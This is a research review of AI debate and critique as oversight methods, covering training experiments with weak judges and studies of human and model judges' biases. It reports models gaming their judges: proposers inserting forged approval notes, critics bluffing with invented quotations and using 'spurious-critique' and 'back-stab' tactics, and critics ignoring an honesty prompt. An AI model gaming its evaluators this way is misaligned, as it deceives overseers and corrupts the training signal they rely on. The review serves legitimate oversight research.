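An oversight method can matter in training even if it barely improves the accuracy of single verdicts. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts and 0 otherwise. If 70% of its ordinary answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, an ordinary answer earns 0.65 on average. Suppose also that one answer in 100 is wrong but contains a forged note of approval, and that the judge accepts 95% of these, or 40% if a critic points out the forgery. Because forgeries are rare, the critic raises the judge's overall accuracy by only about half a percentage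 point, too little for most experiments to detect. But without the critic, a forgery earns 0.95 on average, so training will make forgeries more common. The critic lowers that to 0.40, less than an ordinary answer earns, so training will remove them.

Arcadia Alignment points out that a proposer can also improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's scores favour better answers on average. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference to verdicts, but they decline to conclude that rebuttals have no value in training.

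### The first gains from training debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches and continued the debate from each. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had calibrated on human verdicts.

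Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

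In an experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's speeches, and debates with one turn worked as well as debates with two. Because the debaters argued for assigned answers, the experiment could not test whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

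### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 on competition mathematics problems, half of which they set aside to measure progress. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon rose above it.

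The researchers compared two debate formats, Debate-AB (without a rebuttal) and Debate-ABA (with one), with two ways of training the proposer alone. The baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human raters of RLHF. Here, the judge votes on the solution without reading a critique. The ceiling replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. In the three setups with a judge, the proposer's reward is *r*, its share of the votes, and a critic's is 1 − *r*. For these setups, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

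To train the speakers in a debate, the system picked one turn at random and generated the earlier turns once. It then generated several versions of the chosen turn, played out the rest of the debate from each, and updated the model based on which versions received the highest rewards. This allows, for example, several critiques of the same solution to be compared, instead of critiques of different solutions.

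Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training. In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so it was learning to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. The judge's Matthews correlation, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, fell steadily. In debate, the correlation held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

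The baseline proposer's main trick was to write comments in its solutions as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained against a critic did not learn to write fake comments, although they still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

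Tricks like these can spread from a few problems to many. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the baseline hacked the judge sooner. They also found that skill at winning the judge's votes carried over to new problems more easily than skill at finding correct answers. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

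Two simpler remedies failed. One showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, but the proposer hacked this judge even faster. The other made the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell further.

Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes clumsily. For example, it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Reinforcement learning then brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. After that, only the baseline went on to hack the judge, as it usually did. The researchers consider this a mild test because a model can drop an instruction in its prompt more easily than a goal it has learned.

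### When a rebuttal helped

Adding a rebuttal to the debate did not help with the standard judge. With the weakened judge, which had no private reasoning, debate with a rebuttal kept both the judge and the proposer more accurate than debate without one, and debate without one still did better than the baseline. The proposer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critique alone.

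The transcripts suggest why. Critics facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed. They made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose these false claims. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested could agree with a correct answer, so replies had less to correct.

The rebuttals were also flawed, with proposers using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence for longer debates.

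### Why critiques needed word limits

In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew steadily longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. One likely reason is that if the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so training can't teach the proposer to prefer right ones.

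The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for every word over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits led to similar accuracy, but at 150 words critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

The critic's advantage comes partly from speaking second. It reads the finished solution and looks for the objection most likely to work, while the proposer must write a solution that survives any objection. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this imbalance, because a solution must be very convincing to win. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so they can tolerate a misleading critic as long as the proposer improves.

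But the critics did not fulfill that role. They sometimes found real errors, but they also insisted in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The "Honest Broker" prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions, did not prevent this. Early in training, critics with this prompt often conceded, but the rewards eventually overrode the instructions. By the end, these critics rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack.

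A word limit also constrains honest critics, because explaining why one step in a long proof fails may take more than 150 words. A critic that cannot explain the flaw within the limit may lose to a proposer that is wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect critics in debate training with current models to hack the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do.

A further experiment suggests that the critic could assess solutions better than it could persuade the judge. The researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic using correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The researchers think the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way,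 making the critic better at mathematics would not be enough to make it more helpful to this judge.

### A proposer that improved while the judge got worse

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, published earlier in 2026 by Wells, Velja and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with much more judge hacking by the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B or, in separate runs, the Qwen model itself. In one format, the critic responded once to the solution. In the other, the proposer then rebutted the critic's response, and the critic replied last.

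With the Llama judge, training the proposer through either kind of debate made it more accurate than training a lone consultant did, but less accurate than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods gave similar results. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge began to reject many correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language, a behavior Wells and colleagues call the spurious-critique strategy. Sometimes the critic used what they call the back-stab strategy. It first agreed that the solution was correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, which the proposer could not answer. The same pattern appeared more slowly and less severely with the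 Qwen judge.

The proposer kept improving anyway. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem and favors those that earn more reward than the others. Suppose the critic has misled the judge so badly that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge is right less than 28% of the time. But a correct solution earns five times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, so training still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. The signal disappears only if the critic becomes equally effective against correct and incorrect solutions, as may have happened in the trials without word limits.

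A hacked judge may be acceptable for a while if the developer needs only the proposer's answers, but not if the developer also wants to rely on the judge's verdicts. A developer without correct answers to check against also can't easily tell whether the remaining training signal still favors correct answers.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game more than the particular models. Their critic always gained when the judge rejected a solution, had no separate reason to be honest, and always spoke last. They suggest two repairs:

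1. Penalise the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious.
2. Have both sides submit their final statements at the same time, so that neither can answer the other's.

Neither repair is complete. Under the first, someone still has to decide whether the objection was spurious, and a judge that accepted the objection may also reject the proposer's defence. Under the second, the critic no longer speaks last, but it still reads the solution before choosing its objection. Wells and colleagues had not yet established whether such changes would make the game robust or merely lead critics to use subtler tricks.

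Their positive result is also preliminary. Their reported curves came from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They did not test a fixed critic, so the results do not show whether training the critic helped.

### Best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment addressed that question in July 2026 without training any models. The group instead used best-of-*N* selection, generating many answers and favouring those that the judge scored highest. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every exchange by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

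The procedure for a solution and a critique is a min-max calculation. The critic tries to minimise the judge's score, and the proposer looks for the solution whose score stays highest:

1. For each solution, rank its critiques by how far they lower the judge's score.
2. Average the scores, giving more weight to the most damaging critiques. The stronger the critic is meant to be, the more weight they get.
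3. Rank the solutions by these averages and give more weight to the best ones.
4. Calculate the probability that a solution selected in this way is correct.

Each option's weight is the probability that a player would choose it after drawing *n* options at random from its pool of *N* and keeping the best for its purpose. For the option ranked *k*th from the bottom, this probability is (*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. The researchers can therefore vary each player's strength separately by changing *n*, without generating new options.

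A stronger critic could help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 after three different critiques, and an incorrect one scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 because only the third critique finds the error. An ordinary critic picks one of the three at random, so the incorrect solution has the higher average score, 0.63 against 0.60. The strongest critic always picks the most damaging critique, so the correct solution scores higher, 0.5 against 0.1. But the strongest critic would make the results worse if the most damaging critique were a false objection to the correct solution.

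The group used 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in the formal language Lean). With no critic, selecting programs for the judge's approval made them less likely to be correct. But on the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding an ordinary critic generally improved the proposer's accuracy, and on programs and Lean proofs it countered the judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. Strengthening the critic by selecting its most damaging critiques had no detectable effect on average in any of the three sets.

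Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic helped only because debates use more computation. The group gave a lone proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the lone proposer did better on Lean proofs, so the group has no evidence that a critic is a good use of computation for those proofs.

### What the null result covers

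The null result for the stronger critic averages over very different problems. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten main programming problems, usually because it found a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting for damage made the result worse.

One of the successful critiques found by selection persuaded the judge of a true conclusion with a faulty calculation. The program was meant to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a small network. In one test, the walker starts at a central point joined to two others. It reaches one of them in one step and needs four more on average to reach the other, so the right answer is 5. The program gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and called the program right on this input, which left the judge 59% confident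 in the program. A strong critique gave 4 and called the program wrong, which reduced the judge's confidence to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample because the program does fail on that input, but the same kind of confident, faulty arithmetic could also persuade the judge to reject a correct program.

A follow-up comment on the study distinguished averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which reduces the effect of luck, from searching those critiques for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but searching had very little except in programming debates with a rebuttal. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by sampling several critiques from an ordinary critic, without using an opposed reward.

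The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic, and Arcadia Alignment does not treat the question as settled. With stricter selection, the results depend on fewer critiques and become noisier. The critic also could not reason privately, so it often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, by which time the judge might no longer believe it. On some problems, an ordinary critic already brought the proposer close to perfect accuracy, which left little for a better critic to add.

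### Does the critic have to adapt?

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that training against a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, but they mention these experiments only briefly and give no figures.

*RLAC* (2025) describes training based on a game related to debate. A critic names one likely fault in the proposer's output, such as a test that a program will fail, and an outside check determines whether the fault is real. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the fault is real, and the proposer earns 1 if it is not. The rewards are opposed, as in debate, but the critic cannot win by misleading a judge.

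When the researchers froze the critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the proposer learned to avoid the faults the critic usually looked for. A critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The final programs solved 93.3% of problems with the trained critic, 92.1% with the frozen one, and 91.5% before any training. These scores match the model's results on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The trained critic's advantage over the frozen one there is two problems, so the fall in the frozen critic's success is the more informative result.

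When the task was to write short biographies, proposers facing the frozen critic also said less, giving about 18 correct facts per biography compared with 22 for those facing the trained critic. Their statements were about as accurate, at 82.5% with the frozen critic and 81.7% with the trained one. When the researchers replaced the outside check with random verdicts, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model, so the trained critic's benefit depends on its objections being judged reliably.

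| Study | How the proposer improved | Who ruled on the critique | Fixed critic | Trained or selected critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Weaker model | No better than no critic, in early trials | Higher peak than with no critic, and more stable |
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Weaker model | Not tested | More accurate than with no critic, but the critic hacked the judge |
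| Arcadia Alignment | Selection from 50 solutions | Weaker model | Usually better than no critic | No detectable further gain |
| *RLAC* | Training over several rounds | Outside check | Small gain over no training | Larger gain |

The difference between selection and training could explain much of the disagreement. Selection can only choose among answers that the model already gives. A trick that appears once in 10,000 answers will probably not appear in a sample of 50, but reinforcement learning can make it more common with each update once the model finds it. Selection also treats every problem separately, so it cannot show a trick spreading from one problem to another, as Kenton and colleagues observed. A fixed critic may therefore work well enough on the answers a model gives today but fail on those it would learn to give after long training.

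The training studies also differ from each other. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, so it had less mathematics left to learn. Wells and colleagues also allowed 768 tokens per turn, several times the word limits in the Google DeepMind experiments, and in their longer debates the critic spoke twice. A longer critique and a final unanswered speech both make it easier to win by rhetoric.

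The studies support training a proposer against a critic more strongly than they support giving the two opposed rewards. Proposers trained with a critic were usually more accurate than those optimised only for the judge's approval. It is unclear whether the critic must also be rewarded when the proposer loses, because none of the experiments with a weaker judge isolates the effect of that reward. The trials with a frozen critic do not isolate it either, since freezing the critic removes both its opposed reward and its ability to keep up with the proposer. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the two roles also shared one set of weights, so practice in finding errors might have made the model better or worse at solving problems.

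A cleaner experiment would start every condition with the same critic and give it its own weights. One critic would stay frozen, another would train to defeat the proposer, and a third would train for some other goal, such as agreeing with the average of several independent critiques. Training would have to continue until the baseline starts hacking the judge, because that is when an adaptive critic is most likely to matter.

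### Beyond tasks with an answer key

All the experiments in which models chose their own answers used tasks that a program or reference source can check, such as mathematics, code, grid puzzles, formal proofs and facts about well-known people. Researchers need checkable answers to measure whether a proposer is improving or only becoming more persuasive. But developers who have correct answers can train on them directly, as in the ceiling conditions, so they don't need debate. Debate would be most useful for open-ended research, long reports and questions of judgment, which none of these experiments covered.

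Debate could work less well as a source of training rewards when a task has no objective answer. A critic can show that a program is faulty by giving an input on which it fails, and even a weak judge may be able to check that. It is much harder to settle whether a research plan overlooks an important consideration, so a critic may find it easier to invent such a complaint. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls debate training promising but lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

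Mathematics may be the harder test in one respect, because the judges in the Google DeepMind experiments had to rule on the final answer alone. Even if a critic showed that one step was faulty, the answer could still be right, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. If the task required the reasoning itself to be sound, finding the faulty step would be enough to reject the solution.

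Kenton and colleagues suggest studying open-ended tasks by training with a small judge and measuring progress with a stronger one not used in training. This would reveal tricks that fool only the small judge but miss any that fool both. They found that judge hacking carries over easily from one problem to another, which gives some reason to check whether it also carries over between judges.

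## How judges' biases affect the verdict

Debate helps only if the judge finds a true argument more convincing than an equally polished false one. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in ways that people find unintuitive. A judge therefore can't safely assume that a debater who sounds like an expert is right about a particular claim.

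Competition can neutralise a judge's bias towards a style of argument, because either debater can adopt the style. Suppose a judge who reads two plain arguments picks the true one 70% of the time, and that padding an argument with extra detail makes it more convincing. The true side might then win 78% of the time if only it pads its argument, and 61% if only the false side does. If both do, the effects cancel and the true side wins 70% of the time again. A bias towards a particular answer is harder to neutralise. If a judge believes that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, the side whose answer fits this belief starts with an advantage in every debate about supersonic aircraft.

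### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports 507 decisions by people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each judge first chose between a true and a false general statement about a development, then between two statements that were more specific. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, most judges chose between the specific statements again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

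In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false statement was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that supersonic passenger flights didn't functionally exist, so nobody could have banned them.

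| Method | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the change after consultancy was not. However, the debate group began 10 points behind the consultancy group and finished 9 points ahead, and with so few judges, that 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

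The changes of mind are better evidence because they allow a comparison of judges who started from the same position. Of the judges who were wrong at first, 35% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Of those who were right at first, 11% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. The advantage of debate was that judges seldom abandoned a correct answer, though they did not correct a larger share of their mistakes.

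Accuracy rose most among judges with a false general belief, from 20% to 44%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Among judges with a true general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate, while after debate it rose from 58% to 68%.

After the debate, the researchers also asked 89 judges about a related subtopic instead of the one they had read about. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, so the claim that the benefit carries over to related questions is still tentative.

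The rules may have made some lies easier to refute, because a debater defending a false specific statement also had to defend the false general belief behind it. This requirement kept the two debaters from moving towards the same position, but a debater free to choose its own lie could have admitted that Concorde flew and misreported only the American policy. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

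### Contrary beliefs about COVID-19

Debate also helped people judge claims about COVID-19, a more familiar and controversial subject. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, most of whom judged several claims. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, either as two debaters or as a single consultant arguing an assigned side. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

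Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Mainstream judges were therefore 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics were only about 5 points more accurate with debate, and that difference could be due to chance.

The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, so a judge's general outlook was a poor predictor of whether they would get a specific claim right. For example, someone who believes masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. A judge's first answer to the claim is a more useful measure of prior belief. The next table shows how judges responded to a single consultant who agreed or disagreed with that answer.

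| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% |

A lone consultant who disagreed with the judge was more persuasive when it was right, correcting 75% of the wrong answers it opposed, but it also overturned 51% of the correct ones. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, yet judges changed their answers in about 60% of the sessions with a disagreement.

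As in the October 2026 study, debate did more to preserve correct answers than to correct wrong ones. Among judges who were right and highly confident at the start, 13% switched to a wrong answer after debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. The methods did not differ significantly in how many wrong answers they corrected, whatever the judge's starting confidence.

Debate also gave a better Brier score than consultancy, 0.231 compared with 0.335, but always reporting 50% confidence would have scored almost as well as debate, at 0.25. Judges were still overconfident after a debate.

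### Model judges

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and the small Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. The other five models showed no significant change.

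The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. These models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had less to gain than the people did. The pattern also fits Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results, where debate helped least when the judge was very weak or was the same model as the debaters.

In other runs, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's answers slightly further toward whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with false beliefs and rose from 91% to 93% with true ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with false beliefs. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps its assigned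 belief may just be following the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result by giving model judges personas, made up of the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of particular kinds of people. These judges were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. How well a model substitutes for a biased person therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers induce the bias.

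### Judges who already know the model's answer

People who use AI usually see its answer before they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people could then find its mistakes. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. Half the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

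GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without GPT-4's research questions and 73% with them, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many took their failure to find a contradiction as a sign that the answer was correct. Experts later thought only 39% of the research questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

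Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, the method would stop working as models improved, because people would know better than the model on fewer and fewer questions. However, harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, which would explain the difference in message counts.

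Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing debate in a preliminary experiment. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, so the arguments had no clear benefit. The researchers did not test debates with replies, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods.

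In both a critique and a proposer-critic debate, the judge sees which answer the model proposed, so trust in the model can bias the verdict equally in both. A debate between two assigned answers can hide which one the model proposed. The judge then has no reason to favour either side out of trust in the model, but the developer must find a plausible rival answer for every question.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

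Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters could win votes through style alone. In October 2026 they reported on 369 people who judged debates about four detective stories. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges read the debate but not the story. In most debates, one side used one of four techniques:

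- *Anchoring*, which organises later arguments around the facts that the side stated first.
- *Verbosity*, which uses more words and detail than the argument needs.
- *Jargon*, which uses legal or forensic language to sound authoritative.
- *Fallacies*, such as attacking a distorted version of the other side's case.

Each technique supported the true side as often as the false one. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side would therefore win about 17 points more often when it used a technique than when its opponent did. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant.

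Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Without this filter, the rhetoric would probably have affected people less. But training also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so the filtered debates may resemble what a trained debater would produce.

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to add rhetoric but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out fallacies or explain jargon. They also didn't test critique or consultancy, so the experiment shows a weakness in debate but gives no reason to think that another method would resist the same techniques better.

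Judges were right in about 52% of these debates, so arguing for the truth gave little advantage. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories may have differed in difficulty instead. The other October 2026 study avoided this problem by having both sides write each speech at the same time and showing the speeches in both orders.

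Noticing the rhetoric might help judges resist it. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. But judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so those who had rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. Among judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges' attention to the evidence, like those some researchers have proposed for courts.

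### Whether juries help

A developer could also ask several people to judge each debate. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as open questions whether it helps to pool their judgments, to give confident judges more weight, and to let judges discuss their views first.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises and tests their argument.

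The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but did not meet. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028).

Most of this improvement came from the debate. In a largely overlapping sample, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so a majority vote added about 1 percentage point and a weighted vote about 4. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 67% of the time, but 72 groups are too few to tell whether the gap between that figure and the actual majority-vote result is due to chance.

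Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the jury shares. After the debate, groups were right 83% of the time when most members held a true general belief, but only 42% of the time when most held a false one. If three independent judges are each right 44% of the time, their majority verdict is right only about 41% of the time. A developer needs jurors who make different mistakes, but such jurors are hard to identify without knowing the right answers. Laddha and colleagues found the same difficulty with juries of models.

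Human jurors were no more accurate after a discussion of three to ten minutes (62.2%) than before it (63.0%). In another condition, each person talked with two models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Discussion had larger effects on model juries. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold a true or false belief, had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels with different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, a minority with the right answer adopted the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. The opposite was true in the mixed panels, but these varied both models and personas, so the two effects can't be separated.

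The debaters in this study defended assigned statements, so the jury results describe average performance. Voudouris and colleagues consider worst-case tests crucial, in which a dishonest debater looks for the false claim that judges are most likely to accept. Against such a debater, an error that nearly every juror makes matters more than the jury's average accuracy.

### Whether one critique is more vulnerable

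None of these experiments tested a single critique against a full debate, but they suggest how the two might differ.

A single critique is probably less vulnerable to verbosity than a debate, because the critic has only one turn to pad and a developer can limit the length of that turn. In a debate both sides can pad, which may cancel out the effect on the verdict, but the judge has more to read and may lose track of the evidence.

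*Speaking order* is a bigger problem for single-model critique than for debate. A critic needs an answer to criticise, so it always speaks last, and a developer can't balance out the bias by showing half the judges the reverse order. Bad answers benefit if judges favour the first speaker, and false objections benefit if they favour the last. In a debate between rival answers, both sides can speak at the same time.

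The risk from jargon and fallacies depends on who uses them. A critic can expose them in the proposer's answer without further speeches, but only a reply can expose them in the critique. Replies made little difference when Elasky and colleagues tested cooperative critics, but they helped when Kenton and colleagues trained critics to win against a weakened judge.

The COVID-19 experiment gives a rough idea of how a critique would interact with the judge's prior belief, because a critic that objects to everything the judge believes is like a consultant who always disagrees with the judge's first answer. When consultants did this, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. True contradictions persuaded the judge 75% of the time and false ones 51%, so objections would raise accuracy only if at least 40% of them were true. In the experiment, 37% were. A critic that usually agrees with correct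 answers could easily pass that threshold, but one rewarded for objecting might not. The consultants had three turns and answered questions, so a single written critique might persuade fewer judges, whether it was right or wrong.

A critique could help most with judges' *confirmation bias* towards the model's answer. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers often found nothing that contradicted them. A competent critic would point out any errors they missed. Letting the model reply could then weaken the correction, because the judge would already be inclined to trust the model.

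## Whether debate's purpose can justify its rules

Researchers have proposed word limits for critics, simultaneous closing statements and penalties for spurious objections. They defend these rules by pointing to what debate is for. The defence is an argument in three steps:

1. Debate exists to give a weak judge true verdicts.
2. A particular rule helps the judge reach true verdicts.
3. Therefore, participants in a debate ought to follow that rule.

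The conclusion needs more support than this. It also requires that:

- true verdicts are worth having, given what they cost;
- the rule works with the judges and debaters who will use it;
- debate with the rule does at least as well as the alternatives;
- the rule gives the participant in question a reason to follow it.

Most developers would agree that true verdicts are worth having, but some mistakes matter more than others. A developer whose main fear is approving a dangerous program may accept a rule that makes the judge reject more dangerous programs, even if the judge also rejects more good ones. Experiments are needed to test whether a rule works, and the results can change with the participants. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for example, a rebuttal helped a weakened judge but not the standard one.

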